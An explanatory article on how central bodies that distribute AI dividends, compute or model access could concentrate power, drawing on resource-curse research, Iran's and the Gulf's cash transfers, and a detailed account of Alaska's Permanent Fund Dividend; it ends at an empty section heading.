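# Centrally allocated AI compute, AI dividends and the concentration of power

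## What it means for one body to hand out AI benefits

Artificial intelligence may produce very large profits, and a small number of companies own most of the machines that would generate them. In response, several governments, politicians and AI companies have proposed sharing the gains through an allocating body, a single agency, fund or company that decides who receives a benefit and on what terms.

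A central body can hand out money, computing power or access to AI models. An AI dividend is a regular payment to citizens funded by AI profits, taxes on those profits or shares in AI companies. Most plans that rely on shares would keep them in a public wealth fund (also called a sovereign wealth fund), a state-owned pool of investments whose returns go to citizens or to public spending. Compute means the chips and running time needed to train or use AI models. A compute credit entitles its holder to a set amount of compute, free or below the market price. Access to models can be as simple as a free chatbot subscription.

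The United States' National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC already pool publicly funded computers for wide use. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) counts them among the main public experiments with shared compute. Other plans are far larger. In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the country's largest AI companies through a fund that his office valued at $7 trillion (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

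People who want to share the gains from AI disagree about how distributing them centrally would affect power. It might weaken the companies that own AI, but it might also give whoever runs the scheme lasting power over everyone who comes to depend on it.

### Money, compute and access to models

Two ideas from economics explain why it matters which of these a body hands out. A good is rival if one person's use takes it from another, as with a washing machine in a launderette. A recipe is not rival, since any number of cooks can follow it at once. A good is excludable if its holder can keep particular people out, as a cinema does with anyone who has no ticket. A street lamp is not excludable, because it lights the pavement for everyone who walks past.

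Money is rival and excludable, but once it reaches a bank account, the allocating body has little further say over it. The recipient can spend a dividend on rent, a competitor's AI service or a donation to the opposition. The body's remaining control comes from deciding whether to make the next payment. Compute gives it more control, because the holder of a compute credit usually runs jobs on machines that somebody else owns and can switch off. If the benefit is access to a hosted model, the provider also decides what the model will and will not do. The exception is a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download, since a copy keeps working whatever the original owner later decides.

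Compute is unusually easy to meter and to deny, for reasons that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out in detail. They were writing for policymakers who wanted a handle on AI, and they found one in four properties of the hardware:

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone adds networking, storage or cooling.
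- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and rate them in operations per second.
- It is excludable. Anyone who wants to use a chip must own it or rent it, and whoever physically holds it can, at the crudest, unplug it from the network.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML builds.

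Algorithms, by contrast, are hard to control. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed, because a published idea is very easy to copy.

All of this helps an official who wants to punish someone just as much as one who wants to share compute fairly, since an official who can credit a university with chip-hours can also cut its allocation to zero. A regulator could even deny users access to chips they already own. Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware that would slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renewed its digital licence. They think such a mechanism is warranted, if at all, only against extremely serious harms.

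The same paper gives an early warning that more central "regulatory or allocative authority" over large concentrations of compute would increase centralised control over a resource of growing economic and political importance. It expects powerful actors, including companies, to try to use that authority for their own ends. It also points to the record of centralised power being used to suppress dissent and for entrenchment, meaning changes that make those who hold power harder to remove or compete with. The warning came partly from insiders, since several of the authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper as a whole argues that governing compute is promising. Its proposed safeguards include exempting small-scale computing and tying every control to proper procedures.

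### Five points at which a body has power

A body that allocates AI benefits has power through its choice of recipients, but the way the scheme is funded can also give it power. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposes a one-time tax of 50 per cent, payable in stock, which brings votes and board seats. A tax on profits could raise a lot of money without giving the government any votes, so two schemes that pay the same dividend can leave governments with very different powers over the industry.

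A body that hands out compute or model access must choose suppliers, unless it builds everything itself. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) describes national AI programmes as historically prone to capture at this stage, because they buy mostly from a few favoured domestic firms. Citizens with free accounts may never learn that the body chose one supplier over others.

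The classic account of how recipients are chosen is *The New Property* (1964), by the American legal scholar Charles Reich. Reich described a government that had become a giant dispenser of licences, contracts, jobs and benefits, and asked how this affected the people who lived on them. One of his examples is New York City's Commissioner of Licenses, who controlled trades ranging from bowling alleys to locksmiths. The commissioner had discretion, meaning the freedom to decide case by case instead of by a published rule, and refused a man a junk-cart licence because of old criminal charges, although the latest was more than sixteen years old and the courts had dismissed them all.

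Conditions on a benefit extend the body's power to matters unrelated to it. American courts had often reasoned that a government free to withhold a benefit entirely may grant it on any terms. Reich showed that this reasoning led to home searches in Chicago, where welfare investigators arrived after midnight and looked under beds for men whose presence might disqualify a family. The families had a constitutional right against such searches, but they were unlikely to assert it against the office that provided their welfare.

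The last issue is withdrawal. The United States Supreme Court later ruled, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, that states must offer welfare recipients an in-person hearing before cutting them off, and Resnik (2020) credits the Court with turning parts of Reich's thinking into law. The protection seems to have fallen short of its promise, and *A New New Property*, a later article in the *Columbia Law Review*, judges procedural rights largely ineffectual, especially for people on low incomes. A right to a hearing is of little use to someone who cannot wait for it or afford a lawyer, and a small firm that loses its compute mid-project would be in much the same position.

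### Two claims about central allocation

The case for central allocation starts from the fact that control of AI is already concentrated. Sanders argues that without public ownership, a handful of billionaires will decide the future of AI with virtually no democratic input. Public shares, he argues, would let the government block harmful decisions from inside the companies and would give everyone a share of the returns. Computing power is indeed concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who owns AI chips, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) explains how such ownership gives companies something like the power of a government. A provider's terms of service can determine which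 research is permitted and when an account is suspended, and the people affected can rarely negotiate. On this view, someone will control access to AI either way, and a public body would at least be accountable to voters.

Opponents reply that the scheme only replaces one gatekeeper with another. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* makes the free-market case that the bill would give the federal government significant control over computation and politicise the industry. Lovén thinks the public should govern compute and AI models as infrastructure, but still concludes that each of the usual remedies "relocates capture risk rather than escaping it". A public computing cooperative frees its users from dependence on investors but makes them dependent on whoever writes the allocation rules. If it distributes access to closed models, the people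 who run it become the gatekeepers. Open models alone leave power with the owners of the chips. Lovén proposes combining cooperatives with open models, for instance by requiring cooperatives to offer them. The argument comes from a short opinion piece with no case studies, so the claim that these remedies only relocate the risk is best treated as a hypothesis to test on real schemes.

Another worry is that public allocation merges the two gatekeepers. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that a government with a large stake in AI companies has a reason to remove regulation and suppress those companies' competitors. If the fund gains when Nvidia doubles in value, its managers will support chip sales as keenly as any private investor. Their main precedent is Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies and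 whose government, they say, has held back on climate policy as a result. This is weak evidence about shareholding itself, because Norway would depend on oil revenue even if its fund held no oil shares.

They would rather tax the companies and have governments build public AI models to compete with private ones. That would weaken the tie but not end it, because the tax they favour, on data centres' energy use, also raises more money as data centres multiply. Reich had noticed the general pattern sixty years earlier. Government benefits often created partnerships with parts of private industry, and because applying for them was slow and costly, the process favoured large firms over small ones.

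Garrido-Merchán thinks the choice between market and state leaves out a third arrangement, in which the people who depend on a resource govern it together. The model comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that users had run successfully under their own rules. Unlike firms and regulators, these systems let most of the people affected by the rules help change them. But compute fits the model awkwardly, because the owner of a data centre can shut out anyone. Ostrom's fishermen had a reason to bargain because they could not easily shut one another out of the sea.

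Public allocation can still be worthwhile even though it relocates power, since some gatekeepers are easier to constrain than others. Much seems to depend on whether a scheme adds a source of AI or takes over existing ones. A public computing centre alongside five commercial clouds gives researchers a sixth provider to ask. A single public shareholder with half the votes in every large AI company adds no provider, and might make it more likely that someone refused by one company is refused by all of them.

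### Four questions to put to every scheme

An account of who decides on AI benefits should name the people who can say yes or no, and the people who can remove them. Under the Sanders bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, the president would nominate a commission of seven and the Senate would confirm it. The commission's independence would therefore depend a good deal on how often one party holds both the presidency and the Senate.

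A rule-based benefit goes to everyone who meets published criteria, whatever their politics. *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning and colleagues, 2012) sets two tests for such a benefit: the criteria must be public, and they must actually determine who gets what. Mexico's Progresa programme passes both. It paid mothers in poor families who kept their children in school and took them to medical check-ups, and audits found that the recipients closely matched the criteria. An emergency food programme in Argentina also had formal criteria, but party politicians altered the lists of recipients in 85 of the 127 municipalities that one researcher studied.

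Where the published rule fails, patronage can replace it. Patronage here means using public benefits to reward or secure political support, though Stokes and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for favours to a party's own members. Singapore's government openly repaired public housing first in the districts that had voted for the ruling party. An opposition voter in a loyal district still got the repairs. Under clientelism that voter would not, because the benefit depends on the recipient's own vote or loyalty. A local party worker practises clientelism by putting a family on the food list only in return for its votes. Hicken (2011), in *Clientelism*, quotes the test such a patron applies: "did you (will you) support me?" A benefit can have conditions without being clientelist. For example, a mother can meet a school attendance requirement whichever party she prefers.

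What is the outside option? This is whatever a recipient can still obtain if the allocating body refuses. An employee with two other job offers can say no to a bad boss. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, turned that observation into a small theory. The dependence of A on B, written $D_{ab}$, rises with how much A wants something that B controls, and falls as A finds it easier to get elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. B's power over A is then simply A's dependence on B:

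$$P_{ba} = D_{ab}$$

The same holds in reverse, $P_{ab} = D_{ba}$, and the party that needs the other less has the advantage. A government with its own source of income doesn't need its citizens the way a government that lives on their taxes does.

Scale matters for the same reason. Reich cites a 1955 Wisconsin court case about a Milwaukee rule that barred members of supposedly subversive organisations from public housing. The housing project held a tiny share of the city's rented homes, so the rule put pressure on few people. The judges observed that if the government had owned 90 per cent of all rentals, the same rule would have put pressure on a very considerable number.

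The scheme should be compared with the arrangement that would exist without it, and that arrangement is changing. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described control over computation as fairly widely distributed, and they saw no sign that compute providers were using their position for political ends. Ownership has become more concentrated since, but the owners of chips are not always the ones using them. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers, although their share could grow a great deal within a few years. The alternative also varies by recipient. A university laboratory that loses a public compute grant may have to drop the project, while a citizen who loses a state-funded chatbot may only have to switch to the free version of a commercial one.

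## Oil states, and the argument that AI revenue would free rulers from their citizens

A government that owns an oil field needs much less from its citizens than one that depends on their taxes. Scholars of the Middle East developed a theory from this difference, which writers on AI have since used to argue that AI could make rulers independent of their citizens.

The theory starts from rent, which is income above the cost of producing something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce, counting a normal profit, and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its citizens. Only a few people help produce that revenue, and nearly everyone else distributes or spends it.

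### How oil money loosens the public's hold on a government

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) distinguishes several ways oil could be linked to authoritarian rule. One is taxation. When kings in early modern England and France wanted to raise taxes, their subjects demanded a say in government in return. A ruler with oil revenue can avoid that bargaining by leaving people untaxed.

The ruler can also spend the rent to keep people quiet. Scholars of Mexico think the oil boom of the 1970s helped prop up the country's one-party rule. The ruler may also use the money to crowd out business groups and associations that could one day make demands, though specialists disagree about how deliberate this has been. Kiren Chaudhry thinks Middle Eastern governments of the 1970s set out to destroy independent civic institutions, while Ruth First found no consistent policy against an independent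 business class in Libya.

Governments also spend oil revenue on soldiers. When that revenue surged in the Republic of Congo in the 1990s, the government built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

Ross adds a mechanism that works through society rather than government finances. Ordinary economic growth gives people education and specialised skills, which let them bargain with elites who need those skills. Growth from oil may not have this effect, because oil fields employ very few people.

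John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, disputed the claim about taxes. He argued that harsh taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but never to pressure for democracy.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the theory to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think states and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A state builds schools because educated citizens pay more tax. A software company does its engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor. If AI can do the engineers' work more cheaply, the company has no reason to hire them, and the state that taxes the company has no financial reason to educate their children.

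Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take a similar dependence on AI companies as a sign that the curse had set in. They expect the AI curse to be stronger than the oil curse because oil runs out, which gives even complacent rulers some reason to develop other industries, and because an oil state still needs human clerks and soldiers, whom AI and robots might replace.

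An AI dividend would not solve this problem. Suppose a ruler pays every citizen a comfortable sum out of AI profits, and citizens no longer do any work that the ruler needs. The ruler can cut the payment, attach conditions to it or stop it, and the citizens cannot strike or withhold taxes in response. In the terms of Emerson's theory of power, they depend on a ruler who does not depend on them. The economist Noreena Hertz similarly expects the incomes that technology executives have promised to be "enough to live on but not enough to challenge those in power".

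Yet some rulers who don't need their people have treated them well. *The Intelligence Curse* takes its best example from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog think the two countries differed because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to prevent it.

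Drago and Laine doubt that fear of an uprising will keep restraining rulers. A regime that has bought off its opponents can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. This worry is reasonable, but it assumes a great deal about future technology. The claim about oil is the only part of the argument that anyone can check now.

### Whether oil states really stay undemocratic

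Ross tested the claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. The outcome was each country's score on a scale from 0 (least democratic) to 10, and the model predicted it from conditions five years earlier:

$$\text{Regime}_{i,t} = a + b_1\,\text{Oil}_{i,t-5} + b_2\,\text{Minerals}_{i,t-5} + b_3\,\text{Regime}_{i,t-5} + \text{controls}$$

Here $i$ is the country, $t$ is the year, and oil and minerals are the value of each one's exports as a share of the economy. The controls were income, the Muslim share of the population, membership in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the year. Because the equation includes the country's own earlier score, $b_1$ measures how oil is associated with later change in that score.

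That coefficient was negative. Oil would lower the score of a country as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm goods showed no such effect, which fits the theory, since farming produces little rent and employs many people. The effect of oil was larger in poorer countries. In the model, a new field exporting $10 billion of oil a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per head is $800, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000.

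The evidence on how oil might reduce democracy is weaker. Countries that drew a larger share of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and adding this tax share to the model reduced the oil coefficient by 17 per cent. Oil exporters also spent more on their militaries, but that spending was only weakly associated with less democracy.

Ross reported a bigger weakness in a footnote. His oil result was no longer statistically significant when he added fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with its own past. Statisticians use them because a country with oil may also have had a long authoritarian tradition that would have kept it undemocratic without the oil.

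Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their challenge on that kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose in only 8 of them. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In their main fixed-effects model, which covered 163 countries, they found no harm to democracy from oil and even a slight benefit.

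Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. They pointed out that no country produced much oil before 1918, and that for decades afterwards a handful of Western companies kept most of the rent. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced new contracts on the companies, mostly in the 1970s. According to one study they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

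The timing fits, because the gap between oil producers and other countries opened only after 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, a country had about a 1.7 per cent chance of becoming democratic in any given year, with or without oil. From 1981 to 2002, the chance was 3.7 per cent for countries without oil, 1.56 per cent for oil producers and 0.74 per cent for the largest producers. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic in those decades, as Haber and Menaldo had observed, but the rest of the world democratized much more.

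In Andersen and Ross's regressions with fixed effects, the yearly effect of oil in the later period is negative but not statistically significant when that period starts at 1980. It is significant when they set the break at 1982 or any of the later years they tried. Each $1,000 of oil income per person is then associated with a yearly change about 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale. The estimate grew to about 1.1 points when they allowed five years for oil to have an effect. They admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

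Ranjit Lall (2017) later used statistical methods to fill the gaps in Haber and Menaldo's data, and his results supported Andersen and Ross. PoliSciData's *Correcting the Resource Curse* describes another objection, still unresolved, that survivorship bias could produce a false link between oil and lasting autocracy. Datasets of this kind contain only places that survived as countries, so if oil helped some small monarchies survive, the sample would hold too many oil-rich autocracies. On balance, the evidence favours a real effect since about 1980, mainly in countries that were already authoritarian.

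If Andersen and Ross are right about why oil began to harm democracy, it matters a good deal who collects the rent. Oil did little measurable harm while foreign companies took most of the profit, and the harm began when governments took over. AI profits today go mostly to companies. A large public stake would move them to the state, as nationalisation did with oil profits, and the danger would then depend on how democratic that state already was. Leaving the profits with companies is not reassuring either, since the oil companies of the 1950s were not accountable.

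### Iran's monthly payments and the Gulf's grants

Iran is the closest example of a national dividend in an authoritarian oil state. It lets researchers study how a payment affects the people who receive it, which averages over a hundred countries cannot show. For decades, the government had shared oil wealth by selling fuel at home for far less than it would fetch abroad, which helped people with cars most. In December 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government raised the price of rationed petrol from 1,000 to 4,000 rials a litre and also raised electricity and bread prices. In exchange, it paid nearly every household that applied 455,000 rials a month per member, then worth about $45.

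The government put the first money into people's bank accounts before prices rose, but blocked withdrawals until the day of the increase. The country stayed calm. The transfer came to more than a quarter of the median household's income, and the economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no sign that recipients as a whole worked less.

This benefit was close to rule-based, because the president's opponents received the same amount as his supporters. Its weakness was that the government had fixed the payment in rials, not as a share of revenue. With inflation above 30 per cent in 2012 and 2013, the money soon bought far less, without the government having to announce a cut. Stopping the payment openly was harder. When the next president, Hassan Rouhani, asked better-off families to give it up in 2014, more than nine in ten people signed up for it again.

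The money did little to entrench Ahmadinejad. He had reached his term limit by 2013, the Guardian Council barred his preferred successor from standing, and Rouhani, who had criticised him, won the election. The political system outlasted both presidencies, and it did not rely on payments alone. When the government raised petrol prices again in November 2019, it promised new transfers to about 60 million people, but protests broke out across the country and security forces killed hundreds.

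The Gulf monarchies used far more discretion in handing out money. In January 2011, days after protesters had driven out Tunisia's president, the emir of Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) to every citizen and free basic food for more than a year, officially to mark a set of national anniversaries. Foreign workers, who made up most of the population, got nothing. Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah followed in February and March with packages worth about $130 billion, including a 15 per cent rise for state employees, unemployment benefits and half a million homes. The packages also paid for repression, with 60,000 new posts in the Interior Ministry, which runs the police.

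It is hard to tell how much the money did to prevent protests. Saudi Arabia saw few large protests outside its Eastern Province, but police had also filled the streets on the day activists had chosen for a national demonstration. Bahrain's king promised 1,000 dinars to each family shortly before a planned protest in February. Bahrainis protested in large numbers anyway, and a month later Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support the monarchy. In Kuwait, protesters stormed parliament that November and the prime minister resigned. Qatar had hardly any unrest but still raised state salaries by 60 per cent in September.

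Even an absolute monarch can find it awkward to take money back. Saudi Arabia cut allowances for state employees in September 2016, when oil was cheap, and restored them by royal decree the following April. The employees could not have forced this by voting, but they may have had some influence because the government still needed them to come to work, a need that the intelligence curse would remove.

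### Paying the money out and taxing it back

Some economists propose paying oil revenue directly to citizens first, so that the government has to ask them for it. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed this for Nigeria in *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (2003). Nigeria had earned roughly $350 billion from oil since 1965, yet income per head was no higher in 2000 than in 1970, and the share of people living on less than a dollar a day had risen from about 36 to almost 70 per cent. They blamed these results mainly on waste and corruption.

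Todd Moss and colleagues at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, developed a general version called oil-to-cash. A government would distribute some or all of its resource revenue to citizens in regular, equal and public payments, then tax those payments like any other income.

This may look like moving money in a circle. Suppose the oil brings in $1,000 per citizen and the government wants $600 of it for schools and roads. It could keep the $600 and hand out $400, in which case few people would ever think about the part they did not receive. Under oil-to-cash, $1,000 arrives and the government then has to collect $600, so every citizen knows what the schools cost and has a reason to ask whether they are any good. (Alaska, which pays the best-known oil dividend, has no personal income tax and so runs only the first half of the scheme.)

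The evidence that taxes make people demand more of governments is mixed, and Waterbury's objection also applies here. In Ross's data, the association between taxes and democracy disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to take effect, so people may stop questioning their government over a tax they have grown used to. The scheme would also need the agreement of the rulers it would constrain most.

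With AI revenue, taxing back part of the payment might give citizens less real power over the government. A Nigerian farmer who resents a tax can hide some of the harvest, but a citizen whose entire income is the state's AI dividend can't hide any of it, and a government that met resistance could pay out less the next year. Oil-to-cash would therefore need a rule on the size of the payment that the government could not change alone. If the scheme began while most people still earned wages, taxpayers would have some power to defend that rule.

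### Oligarchs who need customers

Even selfish rulers might pay citizens if they needed them as customers. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, works out when they would. The rulers in the model are oligarchs who each own the modern technology for making one product. Everyone buys one of each product, in the same order from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out.

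Anyone can make a product the old way with $c_O$ units of unskilled labour, and this sets its price. The oligarch needs fewer units, $c_N$, plus a fixed staff of skilled workers. AI then replaces the skilled workers. Each oligarch saves on salaries, but those workers were the middle class who bought the luxuries.

Suppose the state now taxes profits at a rate $\tau$ and pays the proceeds to everyone as a basic income. If each worker earns $l$ from unskilled labour, the number of products that workers can afford is

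$$n = \frac{l}{c_O - \tau\,(c_O - c_N)}$$

Suppose $l = 100$, $c_O = 1$ and $c_N = 0.5$. Workers can buy the first 100 products with no tax, and the first 120 with a tax of one third. The maker of product 120 wants a tax of exactly one third, because a lower tax would leave it with no customers and a higher one would reduce its profit. The maker of bread wants no tax because it already sells to everyone.

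If one oligarch decides policy, that oligarch will usually allow AI and set the basic income just high enough for people to buy the oligarch's product. The exception is when the state cannot collect enough tax. If it can take at most a quarter of profits, workers can afford only about 114 products, so the maker of product 120 would rather block AI and keep the skilled middle class in work. Saint-Paul calls this "post-Fordism", after Henry Ford's decision to pay higher wages.

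The result changes if oligarchs compete by offering money to a policymaker. The policy with the highest total profits then wins. This is AI with no redistribution, because the makers of necessities, who favor it, can outbid the makers of luxuries. The makers of necessities pay to block AI only if they expect popular pressure to force high taxes once it arrives.

So the same owners with the same machines might provide a decent income or none, depending on how they settle their disagreements. Citizens have no say in either case, and the payment depends on what somebody wants to sell them. This is theory without data, and it assumes that owners will want human customers. Drago and Laine reject that assumption in *The Intelligence Curse*. They warn against relying on any arrangement in which people have no power, and they expect much of an automated economy to run without human consumers. Oligarchs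 who could profit by trading chips, energy and land with one another would have no use for customers on a basic income.

### Pensioners and others who already live on transfers

All of these arguments assume that people whose work has no market value lose their claim to support from everyone else. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. Rich people who refuse to contribute can be taken to court. Other taxpayers fund those courts, and they keep paying because they could be taken to court too. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would prevent this arrangement from lasting.

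Trammell and Ho don't rely heavily on this, though. Such an arrangement is an equilibrium among the wealthy, and a shock or a renegotiation could upset it. Robot owners might likewise get into the habit of giving to everyone else each year, but they know of nobody who proposes relying on that. They rank schemes by how much control over capital each gives citizens, and a basic income is near the bottom.

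Pensions seem a poor guide to a world without work. Most pensioners once worked and paid in, they vote in large numbers, and today's workers defend pensions partly because they expect to need them. Workers have a similar reason to defend disability benefits, since anyone can have an accident. The owner of a fleet of robots has no such reason to protect a basic income.

Oil democracies make a better comparison. *The Political Resource Curse* (2014) covered 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway, the usual example, had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. This supports Trammell and Ho for countries that are already democratic when they start receiving AI revenue, but it offers very little to people who live under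 autocrats.

Oil-rich democracies have faced only a mild version of this problem. Norway gets about 70 per cent of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and it still needs teachers, nurses and soldiers, so its government has never had to decide how to treat voters whose work it could do without.

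## Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid almost all its residents an equal sum every year since 1982, and most proposals for an AI dividend name this dividend as their model. The money comes from a public wealth fund that the state built from oil revenue. According to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, about 624,000 of the state's 741,000 people received a payment in 2024, and payments since 1982 total $31.3 billion. Unlike Iran's payments, which came from an authoritarian government, Alaska's are set by people whom residents can vote out.

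### From oil royalties to a bank account

In 1976, shortly before large oil revenues began to arrive, Alaskans voted to amend their constitution. The amendment puts at least 25 per cent of the state's mineral royalties, and some similar income, into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest this money, called the principal, but can't spend it without amending the constitution again. *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017), a state supreme court opinion that decided the dividend's legal status, identifies two aims behind the fund, saving for future generations and preventing wasteful spending.

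Under the amendment, income from those investments goes to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". The legislature has passed a law that puts it in an earnings reserve account inside the fund instead, which a simple majority of legislators can vote to spend. At the end of June 2026 the fund was worth $91.9 billion, of which about $74 billion was principal and $18 billion was in the earnings reserve, counting gains on investments the fund had not yet sold.

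Several bodies share the work that a single allocating body would do in many AI proposals. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), whose six trustees the governor appoints, invests the fund's two accounts together. The legislature sets the dividend by voting an appropriation, which is permission to spend a sum on a stated purpose, and the governor can veto or reduce that appropriation. The Department of Revenue then checks applications and pays people.

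To qualify for the dividend, a person must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay. Children receive the same amount as adults. The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid people according to how long they had lived in the state, but the United States Supreme Court ruled that this violated the constitutional right to equal protection. In 1982 the state made its first payments, giving each eligible resident $1,000.

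A formula in state law, still on the books, says how large the dividend should be. Officials add up the fund's net income over the last five financial years, leaving out unrealised gains. They take 21 per cent of the total, which is slightly more than one average year's income, and assign half of that to dividends. The file on a proposed constitutional amendment, the Alaska Legislature's *SJR 1*, includes the official calculation for 2014. Income over the five years had been $1,590 million, $2,143 million, $1,568 million, $2,928 million and $3,531 million, or $11,760 million in all:

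$$\$11{,}760\text{ million} \times 0.21 \times \frac{1}{2} = \$1{,}234.8\text{ million}$$

Officials added money left over from the year before and subtracted administrative and other costs, which left $1,208.6 million. They divided this among roughly 641,500 expected recipients, and each got $1,884.

The rules on who gets paid leave officials very little discretion. A governor can't send a bigger cheque to a loyal district or strike a critic off the list. Officials have more control over the total. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money set aside for dividends.

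### The 2016 veto and the supreme court

Oil prices fell sharply in 2014 and 2015, and Alaska was soon running a deficit of about $3 billion. At the announcement of the 2015 dividend, a record $2,072, Governor Bill Walker pointed out that paying it would cost the state more than its schools, according to KNOM's *Alaska’s 2015 PFD is $2,072*.

The next year the legislature appropriated an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Walker vetoed about half of it. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but they never held a vote, and each Alaskan received $1,022.

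State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Their case depended on a clause in the state constitution that forbids dedicating revenue, meaning setting it aside in advance for one purpose. The constitution's drafters had wanted each year's legislature and governor to weigh all the demands on public money against one another. The 1976 amendment dedicated royalties to the fund, so it needed an exception to this clause. Wielechowski argued that the exception also covered money leaving the fund. On this reading, "unless otherwise provided by law" allowed the legislature to dedicate investment income to dividends permanently, so the transfer would happen automatically each year and no governor could veto it.

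The court disagreed in August 2017, holding that the exception covered only money going into the fund. Winfree found almost no discussion by the amendment's drafters of dedicating the income, and nothing in the ballot summary or the newspapers of 1976 from which voters could have learned that they were approving such a large change. The legislature must therefore appropriate money for the dividend every year, as it does for any other spending, and the governor can veto the appropriation.

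Even before the ruling, the dividend was protected only by legislators' choice to follow the formula. They had passed the appropriation every year since 1982, apparently in case the courts required it, and had followed the formula for more than three decades, a period when the state could usually afford it. In 2017 they set the dividend at $1,100 themselves, and officials did not calculate what it would have been under the formula.

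### A rule for the withdrawal and none for the dividend

In 2018 the legislature began using the fund's earnings to pay for government as well as dividends. A law passed that year allows the state to withdraw up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, measured over the first five of the previous six financial years. Averaging means that one bad year on the stock market has little effect on the withdrawal. For the financial year ending in June 2027, APFC's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource* gives an average of $79.9 billion and a withdrawal of $4.0 billion. These withdrawals now supply about two-thirds of the state's general revenue.

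Legislators did not repeal the old dividend formula, however. In 2026 it would have required a dividend of about $3,650, costing some $2.4 billion, or 59 per cent of the withdrawal, and leaving the rest for schools, police and everything else. Each year politicians have to decide how much of the formula amount to pay, and since 2016 they have paid considerably less than the formula requires.

| Year | Payment per person | How it came about |
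|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | Set by legislature |
| 2018 | $1,600 | Set by legislature |
| 2019 | $1,606 | Set by legislature |
| 2020 | $992 | Set by legislature |
| 2021 | $1,114 | Set by legislature |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Set by legislature, with energy relief |
| 2023 | $1,312 | Set by legislature |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Set by legislature, including $298 energy relief |
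| 2025 | $1,000 | Set by legislature |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Set by legislature, including $200 energy relief |

Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, noted that the $1,000 dividend paid in 2025 was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. The first dividend, paid in 1982, was also $1,000, which is about $3,300 in today's money.

The Senate Finance Committee has tried to end the yearly argument with a law that would allot 75 per cent of the withdrawal to services and 25 per cent to dividends (the Juneau Empire put the resulting payment at about $1,420). Because this would be an ordinary law, the 2017 ruling would let a later legislature ignore it as easily as the old formula.

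### Campaigning on a full dividend

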